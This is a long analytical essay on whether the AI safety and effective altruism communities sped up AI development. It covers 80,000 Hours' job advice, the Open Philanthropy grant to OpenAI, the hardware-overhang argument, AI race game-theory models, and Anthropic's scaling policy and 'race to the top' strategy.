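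It also rested on a belief that speeding AI up at that time would do little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being in a better position when the most dangerous period came. That belief becomes less plausible as the period gets closer. 80,000 Hours quotes the argument in a footnote and is wary of it, because people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. It generally recommends building skills elsewhere, but it doesn't say the argument is never right.

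### Whether someone else would do the job as well

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by many applicants' assumption that they make no difference because others would take the same job. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more qualified person increases the total amount of work done. The site adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. Whether being completely replaceable would excuse doing harmful work is a moral question.

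Hiring the best candidate usually adds more to the AI industry's output than the difference between that candidate and the runner-up. Suppose the best candidate for a job would produce 100 units of work a year and the runner-up 90. If the best candidate withdraws, the company loses only 10 units. But if the best candidate accepts, the runner-up may take a job at a rival company that would have gone to someone else, who then looks for another. The industry gains 100 units minus whatever the last person in this chain would have produced if they hadn't given up on AI. If the companies are hiring everyone good enough, nobody has to give up, and the industry gains the full 100.

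The figure for a real job is somewhere between those extremes, and nobody seems to have measured it. Salaries offer indirect evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a safety research job at between $295,000 and $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. A company probably wouldn't pay that much if it thought the tenth-best applicant would do nearly as well as the best. But high pay also attracts more applicants, so it doesn't show how many of them are good enough.

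In November 2026, Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that these companies are scared that their staff will decide the companies are the "bad guys", since this would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, employees are fairly hard to replace, and those who do harmful work bear more responsibility for it than the excuse implies. 80,000 Hours thinks safety roles are particularly hard to fill, because they can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of the danger.

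### The dispute over OpenAI's jobs

On 3 July 2024 Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI on its job board. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruitment. He cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and the agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. He chose 80,000 Hours because he thought its board sent more effective altruists into jobs than any other service.

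Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. But he thought that they would need unusual skill to keep the danger in mind while working with colleagues who did not share their priorities, and that a public job board could not select for that skill. After two waves of departures by safety researchers, he wanted OpenAI to show that it was worth joining. He would have removed Anthropic's jobs too, though he thought the case for that was less clear.

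Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied the same day. He agreed about OpenAI's conduct and had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he said that the board recommended roles and did not endorse organisations. About a month earlier, the site had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world would be better off if it did.

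Raemon did not press the point about security, but asked how the site would recognise a job that was about safety in name only. His example was OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher, which he guessed with 60 percent confidence was really a capabilities job. Barnes answered that he judged roles by the description of the team. He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals came to focus less on safety. Raemon objected that this meant trusting a company that had already broken its word. The objection is a good one, because people would already have taken the jobs by the time the year was up.

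A commenter called Elizabeth asked who would benefit from the listings, arguing that anyone able to do important safety work at OpenAI would surely have heard of it already, so the board would mainly influence undecided people who saw a listing as a sign of approval. Jeff Kaufman, who otherwise defended listing useful jobs at bad organisations, conceded that he wasn't convinced seeing these listings would improve anybody's plans. Habryka compared the site to a rating agency, which fails at its job if it can't give bad ratings. He proposed a notice likening work at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making its products less deadly.

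80,000 Hours kept listing the safety and security jobs but changed the wording twice. By 5 July it stated in the listings that it did not necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI. By 8 August it said that it "posted" particular opportunities there, where it had previously "recommended" them, and it mentioned concerns about how OpenAI treated its staff. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it also replaced a link to "considerations" with one to "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called this an improvement.

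The earlier decision to stop listing non-safety roles probably mattered more than the new wording. In February 2024 a staff member had written that the site listed such roles at these companies mainly because they could be the best career step for some readers. Ellen, who quoted the remark in the discussion, had raised concerns with the site in May 2023. He complained that it acted only after OpenAI's safety team collapsed. The site did respond to evidence, but by then it had spent at least a year advertising the kind of jobs it would soon tell people to avoid.

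No public figure seems to exist for how many people took jobs at frontier AI companies because of this advice. 80,000 Hours says it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving to work on risks from AI, but it does not break the number down by employer. Even a full list of their employers would not show how many took their jobs because of the advice, since some would have joined the same companies without it. Critics and defenders of the site can therefore only guess whether it sent the industry a few dozen people or several hundred.

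### The appeal to people already inside

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also advising people who had taken the jobs. Its *What should you do next?* says that frontier company staff have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and suggests how to use it. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who left. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

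The tone became more urgent in the autumn. 80,000 Hours (2026) urged AI company staff on 22 October to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, or to stop it ending badly. It said that anyone who concluded it wasn't should move immediately. Twelve days later Wiblin asked staff to object "loudly and clearly" when their companies did wrong, and sometimes to resign and speak out. He specifically asked Anthropic's employees to oppose the company's draft of a federal law, which he thought would make it far too hard for anyone to halt dangerous work.

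On 30 November, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, went further in *It's still up to us in 2027*. She used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when friends asked whether they should switch to AI safety. She has stopped hedging because she thinks the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months.

If she is right, the substance of the older advice needs to change, as well as its tone. The 2023 review treated career capital as the main benefit of joining an AI company early in a career, but skills are little use to someone who has no time left to apply them. A person with 20 years ahead might reasonably spend two of them learning how to train large models, but someone who expects the decisive moment in 2028 would be spending all the time before it on work that makes it come sooner.

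### Two applicants

Imagine two equally talented people who are both frightened of AI. Ruth applies for a safety job like the one OpenAI advertised in May 2026, whose duties included building tools to interpret how models reason and tracking how much of the company's research its AI systems were doing. Martin applies to a pretraining team at the same company, where he would help train its next and largest model.

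The site's advice favours Ruth, provided that her job is what it appears to be, since job titles can mislead. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an OpenAI vacancy from the summer of 2026 for someone to help leaders and the public understand the impact of the company's safety work. That job is mostly communications, which 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid. Ruth should ask what her team has published, whether it gets the computing power it needs, and what happened to the last person who reported bad news. Martin's job fails the rule of thumb because its main purpose is to make AI more powerful.

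Some invented figures illustrate how much the choice might matter. Suppose that 1,500 people set the pace of pretraining across the industry, that there are 3,000 safety researchers, and that both applicants stay for two years. Suppose also that half of what each does would have happened anyway. By the earlier method, Martin takes two researcher-years away from the safety field. Ruth adds one, or two if access to the company's models doubles the value of her research. Her net contribution falls from two to 1.8 if her work also speeds AI up a tenth as much as Martin's, and to zero if it speeds AI up as much as his. The result therefore depends heavily on how often safety research also advances capabilities.

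Martin could argue that speeding up this company could be good because it is so careful that the world is safer if it wins. He would need much better evidence for this than his admiration for its leaders. Or he could plan to learn all he can and then move to safety research. If half of that later work would have happened without him, he would need four years of it to make up for his two years in pretraining, and he may not have that long if Rodriguez's estimate is right.

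## How much sooner AI came, and how much that matters

On the figures used for Martin, two years in a pretraining team bring powerful AI about six hours closer. The serious dispute is about the community's largest contributions, which were its money, the founders it helped and the researchers who scaled up language models. Estimates of their combined effect range from a few months to more than a decade. The people who made these estimates also disagree about how much a lost year matters, and a few think an earlier start made AI safer.

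### The grant to OpenAI

Most of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced never arrived, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was more than a fifth of what did. If the full amount had been available, the grant would have been 3 percent of it and could have made little difference. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources and that it was comfortable with its share of the total. According to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce far more "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

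When Musk failed to get control of a planned for-profit company in 2017 and suspended his donations, Reid Hoffman had to pay for OpenAI's salaries and operations. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), twice Open Philanthropy's rate of $10 million a year. So the claim that OpenAI did not need the money is wrong, at least for that winter.

OpenAI could still have found the money elsewhere if Open Philanthropy had not made its grant. OpenAI was already 15 months old at the time, and Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". He thinks OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit company and turned to investors before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. He says Altman invited Open Philanthropy to take part but did not press it to, and he hopes that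 taking part slowed AI down.

Someone on the movement's forum objected that research is a gamble, like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors, the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit received gives a 74 percent chance of at least one success. Without the grant, the chance is 65 percent. With the full $1 billion, it would be almost 100 percent either way, so the grant's estimated effect depends on whether one counts the money pledged or the money received. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and a few smaller results.

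How long the grant lasted gives a rough limit on its effect. If OpenAI spent $135 million evenly over the three and a half years between its launch and Microsoft's first investment, the grant's $30 million paid for about nine months. Losing the grant would have delayed OpenAI by that much only if nobody had replaced any of the money, and other companies would have kept developing AI in the meantime. A few weeks seems a fairer guess for AI as a whole, though an organisation that runs out of money at the wrong moment can be delayed much longer.

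Benjamin Hoffman, a critic from the rationalist community, argued soon after the grant that OpenAI had given Open Philanthropy a board seat in exchange for its public backing, because the money was too little to matter to OpenAI. In his view, each organisation was vouching for the other. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. MIRI had received $500,000, a sixtieth as much, which made OpenAI look like the more serious organisation.

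Hoffman treated OpenAI as a billion-dollar organisation, but most of the billion never came, so the $30 million mattered to OpenAI and gave it a financial reason to want the grant. It could have wanted approval as well, so Hoffman may still be right about the endorsement. His argument is a problem for anyone who defends the grant by saying that the money made no difference, because that would mean OpenAI gained mostly approval.

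Karnofsky defended the grant some years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad if nothing else changes. But he found it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had harmed the world. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He did not say which of OpenAI's decisions he had changed as a director. One forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders have no way to assess this second-hand claim.

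### Investors and founders

Tallinn is unsure whether his name helped Anthropic recruit, but he is confident that his money was replaceable. He says venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start without him, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. As a shareholder, he has a motive to believe his money changed little, but Google and Amazon soon invested billions, which suggests he is right.

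He accepts one criticism, that an investor who is easy to replace individually may be harder to replace if everyone who reasons the same way also refuses to invest. Other donors from the community followed much the same policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. But even if all of them had refused in 2021, ordinary investors were available to take their place.

Thiel's £1.4 million investment in DeepMind was the smallest but may have mattered most, because it came when hardly anyone else would pay for research on AGI. FTX's money went to a company that technology giants would soon want to invest in. If DeepMind had failed for lack of money, Google could not have bought it, and Musk and Altman would have had one less reason to start OpenAI. On the other hand, Hassabis, Sutskever and the best-known pioneers of neural networks would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had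 never existed. Without the community's introductions, the field might have had the same talent but no rich company openly trying to build AGI.

Someone persuaded to work on AI safety today probably speeds up AI less than the same person would have in 2015, because belief in AGI is now common. For most of the 2010s, few machine learning researchers took AGI seriously. The safety community did a small share of all capabilities research but a much larger share of the research by people who thought AGI was possible, and some of them founded companies. Others reply that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that those who think hard about what comes next still drive progress. They point to Anthropic, whose staff took the idea of self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did, and which caught up from far behind.

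### Who else would have scaled up language models

The largest estimates of how much sooner AI came depend on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gives much of the credit, or blame, to Amodei's group. One commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, estimated that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without OpenAI's bets on larger models and human feedback. The commenter thought few organisations could have made those bets, and even fewer would have. Another commenter thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own products.

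These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different delays. By 2022 Google's researchers had read the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper and had built PaLM, which was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time, though Google did not sell it. Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far Google was behind once OpenAI had shown that larger models worked better. The longer estimate is of how long Google would have taken to find that out for itself, which depends on when its executives would have paid for a very large model without OpenAI's proof. Ellen's account of their reluctance suggests years, but nobody can tell how long that reluctance would have lasted as the experiment got cheaper every year.

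Readers of Habryka and Pace's post about closing their office tried to estimate how much the rationalist and effective altruist communities as a whole had sped up AI. One contrasted a speed-up of 6 to 48 months with one of more than a decade. Another, who was angry about the speed-up, put its expected size at around five years. A third had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years. A fourth saw only about a 3 percent chance that it was more than a decade, because computing would have become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try.

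Starting work on AGI earlier can also bring AGI forward by less than the length of the head start. One reader argued that without the community, people who play video games would still have kept buying better graphics chips, which happen to suit neural networks, and someone would eventually have persuaded an investor to pay for a large model. The reader thought that even if the community had started serious work on AGI ten years early, a world without it would have reached AGI less than four years after ours.

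These guesses can be combined, but only as an illustration. OpenAI may have brought ChatGPT forward by three to seven years. If half of that was due to people who count as part of the community, and 40 percent of any head start survives until powerful AI arrives, as in the ten-year example, then the community brought powerful AI forward by seven to 17 months. If the community deserves a tenth of the credit instead of half, the estimate falls to one to three months. If it deserves half and the whole head start survives, the estimate rises to 18 to 42 months.

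The commenter who suggested three to seven years called the figure "just my eyeballing" and asked for more informed estimates, but no one has done better. None of the estimates comes from a study, and they often measure different things, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, the arrival of AGI, the effect of one company or the effect of a whole community. There was probably some speed-up, since GPT-3 plainly changed what other companies did, but a speed-up of several decades is very hard to believe. The evidence doesn't support a confident number between those extremes.

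### Whether the lost years were useful ones

On the simplest view, each year by which AI arrives sooner is a year of safety research lost. Some commenters on Critch's post disputed this, arguing that before large language models existed, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that most of what they wrote about aligning one turned out to be irrelevant to the systems companies later built. MIRI, which led this theoretical work, has concluded that its own efforts failed. On this view, the years that matter for safety research are those between the first capable language models and the arrival of dangerous AI.

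Whether the community shortened the time between language models and AGI depends on how far it brought each one forward. One commenter described two possibilities. If the community brought language models forward by ten years and AGI by four, it gave researchers six more years to study real systems, and the acceleration did some good. If language models always lead to AGI after roughly the same interval, because they are impressive enough to attract the necessary money, then both dates moved by about the same amount and researchers gained no extra time. The commenter thought the second possibility was closer to the truth. In that case, the world lost years that would have been of little use for technical research but that governments could have used to prepare.

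Critch thought OpenAI had reduced the danger, mainly by releasing products that were useful but fallible enough for the public to discuss AI in concrete terms. Others in the discussion agreed that ChatGPT had done more than decades of argument to make the risk believable. But ChatGPT also attracted heavy investment, most of it for making AI more powerful. This defence of OpenAI is also hard to combine with the claim that somebody else would soon have built the same thing, because if Google was six months behind, OpenAI warned the public only six months sooner.

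### The hardware-overhang argument

Another defence of speed is that waiting could make progress more sudden. Chips get cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models on them, so if companies hold back for several years and then begin, they can immediately buy much more computing power than before. AI might then go from harmless to dangerous in one or two steps, too fast for anyone to adapt. People call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much the leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more computing power.

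*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes the history that supporters of this argument fear. In a world without Yudkowsky, DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, cloud companies sell modest language models as dull office software, and nobody talks about extinction. Then the companies discover that larger models work much better. Training a model as large as GPT-4 costs millions of dollars, rather than the hundred million or more it cost in our world, and by 2027 AI has caught up with ours, with almost no one working on safety. The essay ends with the caveat that none of this is evidence. Because nobody in that world is investing heavily in AI chips, the scenario also relies on a convenient accident to keep the supply of chips growing, in which the Dutch company ASML licenses its unique chipmaking technology to several other firms.

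A weakness of the argument that pausing AI would create an overhang is that it depends on someone developing better chips during the pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that after a three-year pause $1 billion would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming that computing power per dollar quadruples every year. If it doubles every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, the increase is less than threefold. The commenter multiplied by a further 64 for better algorithms and got 4,096, but this requires researchers to keep improving the algorithms throughout the pause.

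Much of the growth in computing power has come from companies spending more, and without that spending the extra chips would not have been made. OpenAI's nonprofit raised about $135 million in total. Microsoft later invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and The Mendocino Voice reports that in May 2026 Altman told the court he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit. That is nearly 1,500 times what OpenAI's nonprofit raised. ChatGPT also set off a race that led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest in better chips and more capacity to make them. If worried researchers had held back, some of the hardware that was supposed to pile up would never have existed.

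One forecaster used a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate what would happen if the computing power used for training and experiments stopped growing. In the model, if growth stops at the start of 2027, AI that automates coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030, and the further step to superintelligence takes over five years instead of 16 months. If growth stops two years later, automated coding is delayed by only about a year. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but in the model a delay that also holds back computing power slows later progress, which is the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts.

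Experience with other technologies gives the argument little support either. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) reports finding none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. That is a fair reason to expect AI to catch up somewhat, but it does not show that it would catch up completely.

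Yudkowsky and Soares call hardware overhang "a pretty bad argument" for racing ahead in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think racing ahead would be suicidal when researchers are so far from knowing how to align a superintelligence. On that view, making progress smoother has little value because it leads to the same result.

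*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two claims that people often confuse: that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks, and that it makes a pause harmful. The evidence on chips makes the first claim plausible, but only the second would make the community's acceleration a benefit. The second claim requires that most of the progress lost to a pause be made up quickly afterward. It is most believable for the years around 2020, when technology giants could afford to train much larger models than anyone had, so scaling up early used capacity they already had. It is a weak justification for speeding up AI now that companies are buying chips as fast as they can.

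### A break-even calculation

Suppose the community's participation brought powerful AI forward by d years, and each lost year adds r percentage points to the risk of extinction. Participation then has to reduce the risk by more than d × r points in other ways, such as safety research, to leave the world safer. The table gives this break-even figure for several values. The values of r are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a lost year adds to the risk.

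| How much sooner AI arrives (d) | r = 0.1 points a year | r = 1 point a year | r = 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.01 points | 0.08 points | 0.25 points |
| Six months | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Four years | 0.4 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| Ten years | 1 point | 10 points | 30 points |

Even a small acceleration would take a large benefit to offset. If the OpenAI grant brought powerful AI forward by a month, and each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk, Karnofsky's seat on the board had to reduce the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to compensate. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving nearly 7 million lives. A director who made OpenAI take safety more seriously could have achieved this, but only by changing something important.

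Carlsmith's hypothetical race gives a sense of scale for the community's participation as a whole. In it, the risk is 10 percentage points lower if the more careful side wins. If the community's participation had a one in five chance of deciding the race in that side's favor, it reduced the risk by two points. That would offset two years of acceleration if each year adds one point of risk (r = 1), but only eight months if each year adds three (r = 3). If r is 0.1, it would offset 20 years, and almost no one thinks the community sped up AI by that much.

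For a dissenter who believes that AI came five years sooner and that each of those years added two percentage points of risk, participation must have reduced the risk by 10 points to be justified. For a defender who believes that AI came six months sooner and that the risk rises by half a point per year, a reduction of a quarter of a point is enough. These thresholds differ by a factor of 40, mostly because of the disagreement about dates, which accounts for a factor of 10. People who roughly agree about the danger should therefore argue mainly about how long Google would have waited.

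Across the whole debate, however, people disagree more about the value of a year, because r can also be zero or negative. Someone who fully accepts the overhang argument might set it at minus one. Four years of acceleration would then have reduced the risk by four points, even without any safety research. The more the community sped up AI, the better its record would look. A better estimate of how much sooner AI came could not settle an argument between that person and the dissenter, because they would draw opposite conclusions from it.

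A single value of r is also too simple. The safety field loses its last and most productive year to an earlier arrival only if it grows steadily regardless of AI progress, as more students hear about the problem and train for it. If it grows mainly because powerful models frighten people into joining, it also grows sooner, and the loss is much smaller. The rush of interest after ChatGPT suggests that fear of new models explains much of the growth, so r is probably lower than the dissenters assume. It is probably still above zero, because training a researcher or passing a law takes years even when people are frightened.

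## Whether a safety-minded company calms or worsens the race

A company that speeds up AI can still leave the world safer if it makes its rivals more careful. Anthropic's founders hoped to do this, while their critics expected another strong competitor to make everyone hurry. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when each side would be right, and there has also been a record of the rivals' actions since 2023.

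### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses its level of caution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

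A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

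Suppose that there are two teams, that μ and e are both 1, and that nobody knows how capable either team is. If both are completely cautious, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. But the half of races it would have won anyway now carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, which reduces its expected value by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams lower their caution until it reaches 0.5. At that point the winner causes a disaster half the time, so a win is worth half as much, the gain from lowering caution further equals the loss, and neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

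With three teams, each would win only a third of the time, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Caution falls to 1/3, and the risk of disaster rises to 67 percent. In general, s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give.

| What the teams know | Enmity (e) | Two teams | Three teams |
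|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Their own capability only | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 75% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Extra teams usually add danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

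The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public. The strongest team then always wins, and it takes only as much caution as its lead allows. With e at 1, a team that is 0.6 ahead of the next chooses a caution of 0.6. If a new company halves that lead, the leader's caution halves too. This is a serious theoretical argument against founding a strong competitor, and companies can now see roughly where they stand from public test scores.

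Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each of the two hostile teams in the first row has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely cautious. Both would gain from an agreement to stay cautious, but each would also gain by breaking it.

### Adding a team that refuses to cut corners

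In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team cares equally about winning and takes whatever risk serves it best, so any team added has the same preferences as the rest. The model therefore can't show what happens when the newcomer is more careful than the others, and the argument for Anthropic depends on that case.

Changing that one assumption gives a rough idea. With μ and e still at 1 and nobody's capability known, two ordinary teams run a 50 percent risk. If a third team of average ability joins and sets its caution at 0.9 whatever the others do, its caution slows it so much that it wins only about 6 percent of the time. The other two lower their caution slightly, to 0.47, and the total risk stays at about 50 percent. An ordinary third team would have raised the risk to 67 percent.

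If the careful team gets a big advantage, with 0.7 added to its capability, it wins about 45 percent of the time and the risk falls to 43 percent, even though its rivals become much more reckless and choose a caution of only 0.31. In this version, a careful company can provoke its competitors and still make the world safer, but only if it is far stronger than they are and stays careful while winning. Critics may therefore be right that Anthropic makes other companies hurry but wrong about the overall effect.

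These calculations leave out imitation. Anthropic hoped to develop safeguards that rivals would copy because doing so wouldn't slow them down. If copying prevented a disaster in ten more of every hundred races that the ordinary teams won, the average newcomer in the first example would reduce the total risk by about nine percentage points, even though it would hardly ever win. The benefit would shrink if rivals took other risks because they had the safeguards.

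Armstrong's teams choose once, but real companies can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose their speed, from a complete pause to a sprint. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, it can be stable for both to race or for both to hold back, much as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour holding back, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. In that middle range, a company could change the outcome by convincing its rival that it will slow down, even if it invents nothing new.

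*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory version of the race were more likely to pick the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind made them less careful and being ahead made them more careful, and these effects explained their behaviour better than their appetite for risk did. Their first-round choices also predicted their later ones. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are only suggestive. They give some support to both sides, since a careful company that sets an example early might calm the others, but one that overtakes them might make them less careful.

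### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's hope a "race to the top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he gives an example of how it works. He says many recruits join because of a responsible practice the company is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

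This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of people. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz liked the mechanism in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but pointed out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic might cite whatever practice they think it values. Rivals would then get a false impression of what attracts staff.

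Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then commitments, is the best documented test. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI confirms that no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its version in December 2023. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's, which is a little longer than "a few months" suggests.

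Anthropic published the first such framework, but the other companies might have published theirs without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had developed the idea with Karnofsky and was pitching it to the companies. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the summit it held in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Google DeepMind had released its own only days earlier. Without Anthropic, METR and the governments would probably still have asked companies for frameworks, but they would have had no working example to show. Anthropic probably made the frameworks appear sooner and influenced what was in them.

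Adopting a similar policy also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. There is better evidence for the policy's effect inside Anthropic. To meet its own standard, the company built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without a commitment of this kind, because the work needed the cooperation of busy people across the company. Some other developers have since introduced classifiers for bioweapons too. Anthropic wanted this kind of imitation, although every developer also has its own reasons to avoid helping terrorists.

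Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform new rules in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. But they may hesitate to require anything companies have not yet tried, so voluntary policies could also limit how strict the law becomes.

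### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Many of Anthropic's early supporters thought it would study advanced models without setting the pace. The company had held back the first Claude in 2022, and in March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some people who had talked to its leaders understood this as a lasting policy. Moskovitz, an investor, reportedly believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a product launch.

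On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, on most of the common tests. LessWrong users argued over whether the company had broken a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Its defenders said that it had never made such a promise, and nobody has produced a public document containing one. The critics answered that Anthropic had raised money and hired staff with the help of the impression that it had made one, and had done little to correct it.

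Amodei's listeners may have taken a statement of intention as a commitment. Even so, people gave Anthropic money or years of work partly because they expected restraint, and they had reason to feel misled. A promise made only in private conversations is also useless for calming a race, because rivals can't rely on it and outsiders can't tell when a company has broken it.

Claude 3 probably changed the race very little. GPT-4 had been on sale for a year, and its competitors were already training successors. OpenAI released its next important model, GPT-4o, ten weeks after Claude 3, too soon to have built it in response. OpenAI might have hurried the launch or lowered the price because of Claude 3, but an outsider would need to see its internal plans from before Claude 3's release on 4 March to know.

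By 2026 Anthropic was plainly in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game. Amodei now acknowledges the drawback, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the company's record justifies the strategy overall, but he does not estimate how much acceleration it has caused.

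Anthropic used part of its lead for caution. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the race model, a leader with a comfortable margin behaves much like this. An ordinary company might also have held back a model so useful to hackers, but four months is a long time to withhold a product that rivals could not match.

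### The promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 revision dropped the apparent promise to stop even if competitors continued. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest safeguards to the second list.

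Anthropic had three reasons for the change, besides the general worry about less careful rivals. First, it could not tell when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't prove that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. The company had expected its thresholds to make it clear when to call on everyone to act. Instead, it was unclear whether models had crossed them, and few governments would act on such uncertain evidence.

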